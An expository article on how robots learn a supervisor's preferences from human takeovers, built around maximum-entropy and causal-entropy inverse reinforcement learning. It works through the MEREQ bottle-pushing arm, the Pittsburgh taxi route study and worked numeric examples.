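# Learning Human Preferences from Interventions on Robots with Maximum-Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning

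## What it means to learn preferences from interventions

Learning preferences from interventions adapts a robot to the person who supervises it. The person watches the robot work and takes the controls when it does something they do not want. A learning algorithm then uses those takeovers to change the robot's behaviour so that the person has to step in less often. The method is a form of imitation learning, in which robots learn skills from human examples. It suits a robot that already does a job competently but not in the way a particular person would like.

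In ordinary imitation learning, as *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning* (2026) describes it, engineers collect a fixed set of human demonstrations, train the robot on them and then deploy it without a supervisor. When a person does supervise the robot during deployment, they step in only where it is doing badly, so they have less to do as it improves.

### The arm and the bottle

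In *MEREQ*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2024) had a six-jointed robot arm push a wine bottle across a table to a goal position. The arm could already do this, but it pushed at any height along the bottle. Its supervisor wanted it to push near the base, since a push high up can knock the bottle over. The researchers ran the task in simulation, with a program standing in for the supervisor, and on a real industrial arm, where a person steered with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for three-dimensional movement.

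The *state* is everything about the scene that affects what can happen next. Here, that is roughly where the tool tip, the bottle and the goal are, and how the tip is moving. An *action* is one small movement of the tip, at most 1 cm along each of three axes. Each action leads to a new state, and a simulated run lasts 100 actions. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The robot's *prior policy* is the one it has before it learns anything from this supervisor.

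A *reward function* gives a number for each state and action that says how desirable it is. Writing one directly over camera images or joint angles would be hopeless, so Chen and colleagues built theirs from *features*, measurable properties of the state and action, each on a scale from 0 to 1. One feature is the distance from the tool tip to the centre of the bottle, which reaches 1 at 30 cm. Another is the distance from the bottle to the goal, on the same scale. A third measures how hard the tip accelerates, and the last is the height of the tip above the table, which reaches 1 at 10 cm. The reward behind the prior policy is a weighted sum of the first three:

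$$r = -1.0\,f_{\text{bottle}} - 1.0\,f_{\text{goal}} - 0.2\,f_{\text{effort}}$$

The supervisor's reward has the same terms and one more:

$$r_{\text{person}} = r - 0.8\,f_{\text{height}}$$

All the weights are negative, so every feature is a penalty and the best possible score is zero. An example with invented numbers shows what the extra term does. The bottle is 30 cm tall and stands 15 cm from the goal, and the example compares a push at a height of 8 cm with a push at 2 cm.

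| Height of tip | $f_{\text{bottle}}$ | $f_{\text{goal}}$ | $f_{\text{effort}}$ | $f_{\text{height}}$ | Prior reward | Supervisor's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 cm | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | −0.90 | −1.54 |
| 2 cm | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −1.07 | −1.23 |

The high push scores better under the prior reward because it keeps the tip closer to the bottle's centre, but the low push scores better under the supervisor's reward. An arm that pushes high is working properly, but the reward it follows leaves out something the supervisor cares about, so practising longer on that reward would not help.

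However, it rarely makes sense to judge a single step on its own. To push the bottle toward the goal, the arm may first have to swing round behind it, which takes effort for several steps without moving the bottle. A policy is therefore meant to maximize the total reward over a run, usually with *discounting*, which multiplies the reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$ for some number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 61% of its weight. With $\gamma = 0.9$, it keeps about 0.5%, and may no longer outweigh the effort of moving behind the bottle.

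The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines a policy's *feature expectation* as the discounted total of each feature along a run, averaged over the runs the policy produces. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, multiplying the feature expectation by the weights gives the policy's expected total reward. Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore earn the same expected reward whatever the weights are, so an algorithm can compare a robot with a person without knowing the person's weights.

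### The supervision loop

A person watches the robot perform a task. When its behaviour departs from what they want, they take control and continue the task themselves, then hand control back when they are comfortable doing so. An *intervention* is the period between taking control and handing it back.

Two separate things about the person shape the record this leaves, namely when they step in and what they do once they have. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, write them as a gating function $g$, which gives the probability that the person is in control given the recent past, and a human policy $\pi_h$, which gives their actions. The behaviour an onlooker sees is a mixture of the two parties:

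$$\pi' = g\,\pi_h + (1-g)\,\pi_{\text{robot}}$$

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) point out in *MILE* that a supervisor cannot inspect each movement of a robot arm before it happens, so supervisors usually step in based on what they expect the robot to do.

In the simulated bottle task, Chen and colleagues replaced this judgement with fixed rules. After step 20, the stand-in supervisor took over if the bottle was still 3 cm or more from the goal and the tip at least 3 cm above the table for five steps in a row. After step 40, it also took over if the bottle was short of the goal and had almost stopped moving. It returned control to the robot after three consecutive steps in which the tip was low and the bottle was moving, or in which the bottle was close to the goal.

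In an invented run of 100 steps, the arm starts pushing too high, and the supervisor brings the tip down and pushes for a while. Later the tip creeps up again.

| Steps | In control | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | Robot | 25 |
| 26–37 | Person | 12 |
| 38–70 | Robot | 33 |
| 71–78 | Person | 8 |
| 79–100 | Robot | 22 |

The stretches under the robot's control are *policy segments*, and those under the person's control are *expert segments*. ("Expert" is the field's word for whoever supervises. It promises no special skill.) Each time step of human control is one *expert sample*, so this run contains 20 of them. The *intervention rate* is the share of all steps in which the person was in control:

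$$\lambda = \frac{12 + 8}{100} = 0.20$$

Chen and colleagues counted how many expert samples each method needed before the rate fell to 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. This arm's rate of 0.20 is still above all three. The rate measures only time at the controls, so a single takeover of 20 steps would also give 0.20, and the 80 steps the person spent watching do not add to it.

### What a takeover reveals

Taking over from a robot is one of several ways a person can show it what they want, and each way leaves out different information. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) make these ways comparable by treating every piece of feedback as a choice among the options available to the person. The feedback is informative only about how the chosen option differs from the alternatives.

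In a full demonstration, the supervisor chooses one path among all those they could have taken. If they steer the arm from start to finish, the run shows that the bottle should reach the goal and that the tip should stay low, because they chose it over paths that did neither. This provides a lot of evidence about their preferences, but they have to perform the whole task, including the parts the robot already does well.

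Suppose the person instead watches two finished runs and picks the better one. Both runs end with the bottle at the goal, but the arm pushed high in one and low in the other. If the person picks the second, we learn that low is better but nothing about the goal, because both runs reach it. Jeon and colleagues make the same point with a small grid world in which a robot walks to a goal either across a rug or around it. Comparing two paths that both reach the goal rules out rewards that favour walking on the rug, but gives no information about the value of reaching the goal.

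An emergency stop gives even less information, because the person can only press the button or leave it alone. The natural interpretation, which *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) also adopts, is that the person preferred a path on which the robot freezes to the path it would otherwise have followed. If someone stops the arm at step 26, the robot has evidence that continuing was worse than standing still, but no evidence about what would have been better. The problem may have been the height of the tip, the speed, or a glass standing behind the bottle.

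A takeover includes something like that stop, followed by a demonstration. At step 26 the person judges that the robot's course is bad enough to be worth the effort of interrupting, and over the next 12 steps they show what they would do from that position. In the bottle task they first lower the tip, which considerably narrows down what they might have objected to. An expert segment doesn't show the rest of the task, however. Twelve steps in the middle of a run may reveal very little about where the bottle should end up, since the robot was already taking it there. The steps before and after the takeover also carry some information. Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that when a supervisor leaves the robot alone, this is a sign that its actions were good enough, and that many methods discard this information.

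### The problem in formal terms

The learner starts with a prior policy $\pi$ that is good at some reward $r$, which it is not given. A person with a different reward, $r_{\text{person}}$, supervises. The aim is to learn a new policy $\hat\pi$ that behaves as the best policy for $r_{\text{person}}$ would.

Since no one can read $r_{\text{person}}$ off the person, Chen and colleagues judge success by how rarely the person still intervenes. They fix a target rate $\delta$ and look for the method that gets there on the least human effort. If $\xi^e_k$ is the $k$-th expert segment over the whole of training and $|\xi^e_k|$ its length in steps, the problem is

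$$\text{minimise } \sum_k |\xi^e_k| \quad \text{subject to } \lambda \le \delta .$$

This sum leaves out robot time. The formulation assumes a simulator in which the robot can practise without limit between sessions with the person, and it treats human attention as the scarce resource. That seems right for a laboratory arm with a good physics model, but less obviously right for a robot that handles cloth or food, where a faithful simulator may be harder to get than human attention. The formulation also assumes that the supervisor has one stable reward and intervenes because of it.

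The statement does not specify how much of $r_{\text{person}}$ the learner should estimate. In the bottle task, the supervisor's reward has four weights, and the prior policy already accounts for three of them. The learner could estimate all four weights, or only the missing one, which is −0.8 on height.

### Why infer a reward at all

The simpler approach is to train the robot to do what the person did in each state they took over, and methods of this kind often work well. The alternative is *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. The robot then trains on the inferred reward using ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds a policy that earns a given reward. Ng and Russell gave the inverse problem an early formal treatment in *Algorithms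 for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to tasks such as driving, where people can show what they want more easily than they can write down how to trade one aim against another.

The main argument for learning a reward first is that it also applies in situations the person never demonstrated. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. Copying the expert's turns doesn't help at a junction the expert never visited, but a robot that has worked out that the expert favours fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets it has no example of. Similarly, in the bottle task, the 20 expert samples in the run above mostly show a tip coming down from too high, with the bottle in two particular places. A height penalty with a single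 weight of 0.8 applies wherever the bottle starts and wherever the goal is.

Copying is also known to compound errors over long runs. A small error puts the robot in a state slightly unlike its training examples, where it makes a larger error. Takeovers reduce this problem because the person acts in states the robot itself has reached. But Chen and colleagues stress that a policy trained only on corrections fits those corrections and can lose skills it had before. For example, an arm could learn to lower its tip well but get worse at pushing.

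A robot that copies people's corrections may also be copying poor actions. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks, for 24 runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. People tended to step in when progress had stalled, and their corrections were often poor, worse on average than full human demonstrations. In the same states, the robot's final policy chose actions at least as good as the person's. This is decent evidence against treating corrections as model answers, but weaker evidence for inferring a reward from them, because the robot in that study already had a reward signal for completing the task and used the corrections only to guide its search.

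Inferring preferences has limitations that copying actions avoids. The learner can only find preferences that its features can express. If Chen and colleagues had left out the height of the tip, the learner could not have found a weight for it from any number of takeovers. Behaviour alone also never determines the reward. Gammelli and colleagues note that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything an expert does, because every policy is then equally good, and many less trivial rewards also fit the same actions. Someone who lowers the tip may dislike height or a wobbling bottle, and 12 steps of data could fit both explanations. To narrow down the possible rewards, the learner needs an assumption about how a person's actions depend on their reward, including how often they act against it by mistake, and maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning supplies one.

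## Modelling the person with maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning models a person's behaviour as a random choice among paths, where a path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward. A *path* is the full sequence of states and actions in a run. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced the method in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to predict the routes of taxi drivers, using data from complete trips. The method is easiest to understand when a person performs the whole task, with no takeovers.

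### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

Many rewards, including one that is zero everywhere, fit the same behaviour, so Abbeel and Ng aimed only to find a policy whose feature expectation matches the person's. But many policies can match it, and some of them behave very differently from the person.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008), a companion paper on the same drivers, gives an example of behaviour that matching feature totals does not rule out. A driver covers 136.3 miles of interstate and crosses 12 bridges in a month. A model could match both totals by avoiding interstates and bridges on every trip except one, on which it circles on the interstate for 136 miles and crosses 12 bridges.

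Another approach, maximum-margin planning, picks the reward under which the person's behaviour scores higher than the alternatives by the widest margin. Gammelli and colleagues consider it highly effective when one reward is clearly better than the others. It works less well when the person is imperfect, because there may be no reward that makes their behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. For example, someone steering a robot arm with a SpaceMouse will wobble, and no sensible reward makes the wobble optimal.

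### The least committed distribution

Ziebart and colleagues resolved the ambiguity with a principle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes published in 1957. Of all the probability distributions that agree with what is known, the principle selects the one with the highest *entropy*, which measures how spread out a distribution is. A distribution with lower entropy would favour some paths without support from the data. The month with a single 136-mile loop has very low entropy, so the principle rules it out and spreads the interstate driving over many trips.

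The maximum-entropy principle can also be justified in terms of prediction. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if an adversary can pick the true distribution from all those consistent with the data, the maximum-entropy choice gives the smallest expected log loss, a standard penalty for assigning low probability to what happens. This is a worst-case guarantee and doesn't show that people's behaviour follows the maximum-entropy distribution.

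The derivation is short if each action has a single certain result. Write $\zeta$ for a path, $f_\zeta$ for its feature totals and $\tilde f$ for the average of those totals over the person's demonstrations. The problem is to choose probabilities $P(\zeta)$ that maximise the entropy

$$H = -\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$$

while keeping $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta = \tilde f$ and $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) = 1$. The standard technique attaches a multiplier to each constraint: a vector $\theta$ with one entry per feature, and a number $\mu$ for the requirement that probabilities sum to one.

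$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta) + \theta^\top\Big(\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta - \tilde f\Big) + \mu\Big(\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) - 1\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\zeta)$ to zero gives

$$-\log P(\zeta) - 1 + \theta^\top f_\zeta + \mu = 0 .$$

So $P(\zeta)$ equals $e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}$ times a factor that is the same for every path. That factor has to make the probabilities sum to one, which fixes it:

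$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)}, \qquad Z(\theta) = \sum_{\zeta'} e^{\theta^\top f_{\zeta'}} .$$

The sum $Z(\theta)$ is the *partition function*. The derivation starts from entropy and feature averages, without assuming a reward, and produces a weighted sum of features in the exponent. Inverse reinforcement learning treats this weighted sum as the path's reward and the multipliers $\theta$ as the person's weights.

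Under this distribution, paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path $e \approx 2.72$ times as likely. Researchers call someone who chooses this way *Boltzmann-rational*. Doubling every weight doesn't change the best path, so a perfect optimiser would behave the same. But it squares the odds between any two paths, so a Boltzmann-rational person would choose high-reward paths much more consistently. The fitted weights therefore combine how much the person cares about each feature with how reliably they act on those preferences, and only the ratios between weights show how they trade one feature against another.

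### Fitting the weights

To find $\theta$, the learner maximises the probability of what the person did. Averaged over the demonstrations, the logarithm of that probability is

$$L(\theta) = \theta^\top \tilde f - \log Z(\theta) .$$

The derivative of $\log Z(\theta)$ is the model's own average of the features, $\sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta$, so the gradient is

$$\nabla L(\theta) = \tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta .$$

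This gradient is the observed feature totals minus the expected ones. If the person's paths have less height than the model's paths, the height weight goes down and high paths become less likely. The process stops when the two are equal, which is the constraint the derivation started from. $L$ is concave when actions have deterministic results, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

For example, suppose the only decision is whether an arm pushes a bottle at a contact height of 0, 0.5 or 1, and height is the only feature. In ten pushes, the person chose height 0 eight times and 0.5 twice, and never chose 1. The observed average height is $(8 \times 0 + 2 \times 0.5)/10 = 0.1$.

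The weight starts at zero, so all three pushes have probability 1/3, the expected height is 0.5 and the gradient is $0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4$. With a step size of 1, the weight moves to −0.4. The next gradient is a little smaller in magnitude because the model now gives the low push a higher probability.

| | Height weight | P(0) | P(0.5) | P(1) | Expected height | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
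| Start | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.500 | −0.400 |
| After one step | −0.40 | 0.402 | 0.329 | 0.269 | 0.434 | −0.334 |
| After two steps | −0.73 | 0.460 | 0.319 | 0.221 | 0.380 | −0.280 |
| Fitted | −3.45 | 0.826 | 0.147 | 0.026 | 0.100 | 0 |

The fit doesn't reproduce the counts exactly. The person chose the middle push 20% of the time, but the model gives it a probability of 14.7%, and gives 2.6% to a push the person never made. The model only has to match the average height, so a person who chose height 0 nine times and height 1 once would get the same weight. To tell those two people apart, the learner would need another feature, such as one that is 1 for the highest push and 0 otherwise.

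Ten choices also give only a rough estimate of the weight. If the person had made one middle push instead of two, the fitted weight would be −4.75. If they had pushed at height 0 all ten times, no finite weight would fit best, because a lower one would always fit better. Ziebart and colleagues deal with this by penalising large weights, which amounts to requiring the model to match the observed averages only approximately. Short expert segments will often need such a penalty, since someone who takes over for a few seconds may well do the same thing every time.

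### Computing the expected features over a long run

$Z$ is easy to add up by hand for three possible pushes, but a run of 100 steps with five actions at each step has about $8 \times 10^{69}$ paths. The algorithm of Ziebart and colleagues avoids listing them by working through the states twice, first backward from the end and then forward from the start. Let $r(s)$ be the reward of state $s$ under the current weights and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to $s'$.

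1. Set $Z_s = 1$ for every state in which a run may end.
2. Work backward for $N$ steps. For each action, compute $Z_{s,a} = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, e^{r(s)} Z_{s'}$, and for each state add up its actions, $Z_s = \sum_a Z_{s,a}$.
3. Divide to get the probability of each action: $P(a \mid s) = Z_{s,a}/Z_s$.
4. Set $D_{s,1}$ to the probability that a run starts in $s$.
5. Work forward, passing probability along: $D_{s',t+1} = \sum_s \sum_a D_{s,t}\, P(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$.
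6. Add up the visits to each state over time, $D_s = \sum_t D_{s,t}$.

When transitions are deterministic, $Z_s$ is the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all paths from $s$. An action is likely if many high-reward paths begin with it. The expected features are $\sum_s D_s f_s$, and subtracting them from $\tilde f$ gives the gradient. Each update of the weights needs a new pair of passes, but the work grows only linearly with the length of the run.

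(In step 5 the 2008 paper prints the two states the wrong way round. The version above agrees with the formula from a 2010 revision that Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through.)

Ziebart and colleagues use a small road map to show why it matters that whole paths compete with one another. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. One road out of A is route 3, which runs straight to B, and the other forks into routes 1 and 2. For simplicity, let every route have a total reward of 0.

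Computed backward from B, $Z$ is 1 at B, 2 at the fork and $2 + 1 = 3$ at A. A driver at A heads for the fork with probability 2/3 and takes each of the two roads there with probability 1/2, so each route has probability 1/3. An older kind of model, used by Ramachandran and Amir and by Neu and Szepesvári, normalises action by action, making the probability of each action proportional to $e^{Q^*(s,a)}$, where $Q^*$ is the reward of the *best* way to continue after it. The best continuation has a reward of 0 for both roads out of A, so the driver takes each with probability 1/2. Route 3 then has probability 1/2, and routes 1 and 2 have probability 1/4 each.

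Suppose a driver uses the three routes equally often. The action-by-action model assigns route 3 a probability of one half when all three have equal reward, so a learner that observes it only a third of the time infers that the driver slightly dislikes it. The probabilities the model assigns to the same three routes can change on the return trip, where the roads fork in different places. The model can also make the path with the highest reward less probable than a worse one. Its likelihood may have several peaks, so a search can stop at the wrong weights.

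Whole-path competition has a problem too, because it ignores how similar paths are. If routes 1 and 2 are identical apart from one block, most people would call them one route and expect a 50–50 split at A. The path model still gives that side two thirds of the probability because it counts them as two paths. A robot arm has a huge number of nearly identical paths, so the problem isn't rare.

### The taxi study

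Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. GPS loggers in the cabs recorded more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks, and the researchers matched the traces to a map of more than 300,000 road segments. They split the record into about 13,000 trips, discarded roughly 30% as too short, too circular or too noisy, and trained on a fifth of the rest. That left 7,403 trips for testing. The reward had 22 features, which counted the turns of each kind and the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed category and with each number of lanes. All the drivers shared one set of weights.

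For each test trip, the models received the start and the destination and had to predict the route.

| Model | Route distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest time | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Action by action, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, lowest-cost path | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
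| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model did best on every measure, and the differences were statistically significant. But most of its gain over fastest-time routing comes from learning drivers' preferences at all, since the action-by-action weights get within about one percentage point of it. Its advantage is larger in the last column, where it gave a typical test route nearly three times the probability that the action-by-action model did. This result is arguably more relevant to inferring preferences, because the fit depends on the probabilities, not just the single most likely path.

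The overall size of the weights has no meaning, so Ziebart and colleagues converted them to seconds, using a mile of interstate driven at 65 miles per hour as the unit. Drivers behaved as though each additional road segment added 1.4 seconds to the trip, which discourages routes made of many short streets. No one could check this figure against the drivers' real preferences, because the routes were the only record of them.

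Snoswell and colleagues later tested the original 2008 algorithm on GPS traces from taxis in Porto, filtered down to 19,359 trips, with 14 road features. It predicted routes much worse than assuming that drivers take the shortest path, while their own algorithm for the same path model beat the shortest-path rule. This suggests the problem was how the older algorithm computes the expected features, not the assumption that good paths are exponentially more likely. In Pittsburgh, Ziebart and colleagues had searched only a fixed class of reasonably good paths, which may partly explain why the algorithm worked there.

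### When actions have uncertain results

A road network is a convenient place to start because a driver who turns left is certain to end up on the left-hand road. A push is less predictable because it can slip or topple the bottle. The path then depends on chance as well as the person's choices, and the model has to separate the two.

The exact treatment in the 2008 paper averages over every possible way the dice could fall in every state, which is far too many to compute. Ziebart and colleagues therefore assumed that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour and that the partition function is the same however the dice fall. This gave them an approximation:

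$$P(\zeta) \approx \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)} \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

This formula multiplies the earlier one by the probability of each outcome. A high enough reward can then outweigh any low probability, so the model in effect lets the person choose outcomes that depend on chance.

Gleave and Toyer illustrate the problem with an example they simplified from Ziebart's *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). A safe road leads to a goal worth 1. A shortcut reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a place worth −100. Without discounting, the approximation gives the safe road a weight of $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the shortcut that reaches the goal $\tfrac12 e^1 \approx 1.36$, and the shortcut that fails almost zero. After normalising, the model predicts that people take the shortcut a third of the time and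 that it virtually always reaches the goal. With a small enough discount factor, the model favours the shortcut.

This also distorts the inferred reward. Lowering the −100 to −1,000,000 changes none of these probabilities, because the unlucky path already had almost no weight. So if a person never takes the shortcut, the learner can't attribute this to fear of the bad outcome and has to penalise some feature of the shortcut itself. Similarly, if a supervisor keeps the arm low only because high pushes sometimes topple the bottle, the learner would infer a dislike of height. The mistake would show when the arm had to push a squat object that could not fall over.

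Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by changing which entropy to maximise. The ordinary entropy of a path includes the randomness of the world, so maximising it gives credit for actions with uncertain results. *Causal entropy* counts only the uncertainty in the person's actions, each given what they could have known when they took it:

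$$H(A \,\|\, S) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(a_t \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t-1})\big]$$

Here $s_{1:t}$ means the states up to and including time $t$, so no action depends on an outcome that comes later. The feature constraints stay the same. Setting derivatives to zero as before now yields a recursion that runs backward from the end of the task. Gleave and Toyer write it with a discount factor:

$$Q(s,a) = \theta^\top f(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

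$$V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a \mid s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}$$

$Q$ is the *soft Q-function*, the value of taking an action and then following the policy $\pi$, and $V$ is the corresponding value of a state. At the last step, $Q$ is the immediate reward. The policy $\pi$ is the *maximum-entropy policy*, which maximises the sum of expected reward and causal entropy. Without the entropy term, the log of the sum of exponentials would become a maximum, giving the ordinary recursion for finding an optimal policy.

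The log-sum adds a bonus for keeping options open. In the road example, the soft value of the fork is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, although each route beyond it is worth 0. This bonus, which the older action-by-action model lacks, sends two thirds of drivers toward the fork. In the three-push example, the soft Q-values are 0, −1.72 and −3.45, and the value of the state is 0.19. The probability of the lowest push is $e^{0 - 0.19} = 0.826$, as before.

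The models agree in these cases because every action has a certain result and the starting state is fixed. Gleave and Toyer prove that the causal model reduces to the 2008 formula under those conditions. When results are random, the causal recursion averages the soft values of the possible outcomes, whereas the older backward pass averages their exponentials and then takes the logarithm. The causal recursion therefore gives the shortcut a soft Q-value of $\tfrac12(1) + \tfrac12(-100) = -49.5$, against 1 for the safe road. The chance of taking the shortcut falls from a third under the older model to about $10^{-22}$.

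Much as before, the learner computes the soft Q-function for the current weights, follows the resulting policy forward to find its feature expectation, and moves the weights by the observed features minus the expected ones. A neural network can replace the weighted sum of features, because maximising the likelihood still makes sense. According to Gleave and Toyer, the argument from matching averages and maximum entropy no longer applies to a neural network, but the method still appears to work well in practice.

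The 2010 paper compares the two treatments of chance in a simulated chase. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and each attempted move succeeded only with some probability. In six versions of the game, the causal model consistently predicted the agents' next actions better than a model that treated chance outcomes as if the agents could choose them. Another experiment used five deliberately noisy attempts to hover a simulated helicopter. Maximum-margin planning learned a poor controller from these flights, while the controller that was optimal for the cost inferred by the causal model did better than the flights themselves. Both experiments used artificial behaviour, and the noise in the helicopter flights was random, which is the kind the model can handle best.

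Some implementations still use the 2008 passes, which have a further problem when outcomes are random. The path formula makes lucky outcomes more likely than they really are, but the forward pass in step 5 uses the true transition probabilities, so it doesn't compute the averages that the formula implies. Snoswell and colleagues show this with a world where every action leads to every state with equal probability. The forward pass then gives the same visits whatever the reward, while the formula gives higher probability to paths through high-reward states.

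They replaced it with an exact calculation and tried both on a 16-square grid of slippery ice, with 50 demonstrations. The value lost by planning with the inferred reward fell from 634 to 55. However, their calculation is exact for the 2008 formula, so it keeps that formula's assumption about luck. Causal entropy is the safer basis for a robot whose actions often go wrong.

### What the model assumes about the person

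The model can fit the behaviour of a person who doesn't optimise perfectly. It gives every feasible path a probability above zero, so one clumsy movement can't make the data impossible to explain. Gleave and Toyer write that the entropy term lets the model treat suboptimal actions as random mistakes. In the three-push example, the two middle pushes only made the height weight less extreme.

The assumption about how people make mistakes is fairly strong, though. The probability of an error has to fall exponentially with the reward it loses over the rest of the run, so a supervisor should make small errors often and disastrous ones almost never. The supervisor also has to anticipate everything that may follow an action, with the correct odds, because the soft Q-function includes both. Someone who has never driven the arm before may have a poor idea of either. The same set of weights determines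 how consistent the supervisor is throughout the run, even if they steer carefully near the bottle and carelessly everywhere else. A person who errs in the same direction every time violates the assumption completely, and the learner then treats the regular mistake as a preference.

Some of what the model treats as noise is not error. In *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues name two sources of the noise: the person may know something that the learner doesn't, or their choices may themselves be random. The cab study's companion paper has some evidence of the first. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students which route they would take between two familiar places in six situations, such as rush hour or after snow. Only six students gave the same answer every time. A learner without features for traffic and weather would treat the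 other 15 as inconsistent, although they had adapted to the conditions.

The robot arm could either sample its pushes from the fitted distribution or maximise the inferred reward. If it samples, it will match the person's average height, but it will also push at height 0.5 about 15% of the time and at height 1 about 3% of the time. If it maximises the reward, it will always push at height 0. That is an improvement if the person's two middle pushes were mistakes, but it is wrong if the person pushed higher for a reason, perhaps because something was in the way at the base. The ten recorded heights aren't enough to tell which is the case.

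## Turning the intervention record into data

The ten pushes in the three-push example were easy to use as data because the person made every choice and always started from the same position. In a supervised run, the robot chooses most of the actions. The record lists the state, the action, and who was in control at each step. Before fitting any weights, the learner needs a rule for which steps are evidence about the person's reward and what to infer from them.

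In the invented bottle run, the person controlled steps 26–37 and 71–78, and the robot controlled the other 80. The learner could use the person's 20 steps alone. It could also include some of the robot's steps, because the person watched them and didn't object. Or it could model the decision to take over, which makes every step informative to some degree but requires more assumptions about the person.

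### Using only the person's steps

The simplest rule treats each expert segment as a short sample from the maximum-entropy distribution over paths and ignores everything else. Chen and colleagues start from this rule. They assume the segments are independent given the weights, so the log-likelihoods add up. For $n$ expert segments, and leaving out a term that doesn't depend on the weights,

$$\log p(\xi^e_1,\dots,\xi^e_n \mid \theta) = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\theta^\top f(\xi^e_k) - \log Z_k(\theta)\Big].$$

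Here $f(\xi^e_k)$ is the feature totals over the $k$-th segment, and $Z_k$ is the partition function over all segments of the same length. The gradient is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big(f(\xi^e_k) - \mathbb{E}\big[f(\xi_k)\big]\Big),$$

which is again the observed features minus the expected ones. To estimate the expected part, Chen and colleagues simulate whole runs of the current policy and give each segment a share in proportion to its length. A 12-step segment from a 100-step run gets 12% of the average feature totals of a full run.

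This shortcut ignores where the segments begin. People take over when the robot is doing something wrong, so the segments start in states that aren't typical of a full run. Suppose the tip is 8 cm above the table when the person takes over at step 26. They lower it by 1 cm per step, as fast as the arm can move, and then hold it at 2 cm. Over the 12 steps, the height feature adds up to $0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 7 \times 0.2 = 3.9$. Suppose also that the learner's current policy is already right and keeps the tip at 2 cm throughout. The segment's share of the expected height is then $12 \times 0.2 = 2.4$, and it contributes $3.9 - 2.4 = 1.5$ to the gradient. This positive contribution would weaken the learned height penalty, even though the person lowered the tip as fast as they could.

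Starting the simulated segments in the recorded takeover state removes this error. Every policy then has to spend its first few steps coming down from 8 cm, so the learner compares the person's actions only with alternatives that were available to them. The simulator must be able to restart from any recorded state, which is easy for an arm and a bottle but much harder for a crumpled shirt.

The end of a segment causes a similar problem. The likelihood counts only the reward earned before the person lets go. If they swing the arm behind the bottle and hand back control, the segment contains effort but no progress toward the goal, and the learner may infer that they like effort. One remedy is to add the soft value $V$ of the state at hand-back to the segment's reward, which credits the person for the position they left the arm in. But $V$ is calculated as if the person would steer for the rest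 of the run, even though the robot is about to take control again.

The independence assumption is milder. If the person's actions depend only on the current state and their reward, the segments are independent once we fix their starting states. The assumption fails if the person gets tired or gets better with the controller during the session. Also, 20 expert samples from two takeovers aren't 20 separate decisions, because once someone has decided to lower the tip, the next five steps follow almost automatically.

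Even when handled well, expert segments don't show how the robot got into trouble. *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that can go left or right at a first junction. Going right is fine, but going left leads to a bad junction, where the person takes over and turns left. HG-DAgger, a method that copies the person's actions during takeovers and discards the rest, can learn to go left at both junctions. It then copies the person perfectly, with a training loss of zero, but the person still has to take over on every run.

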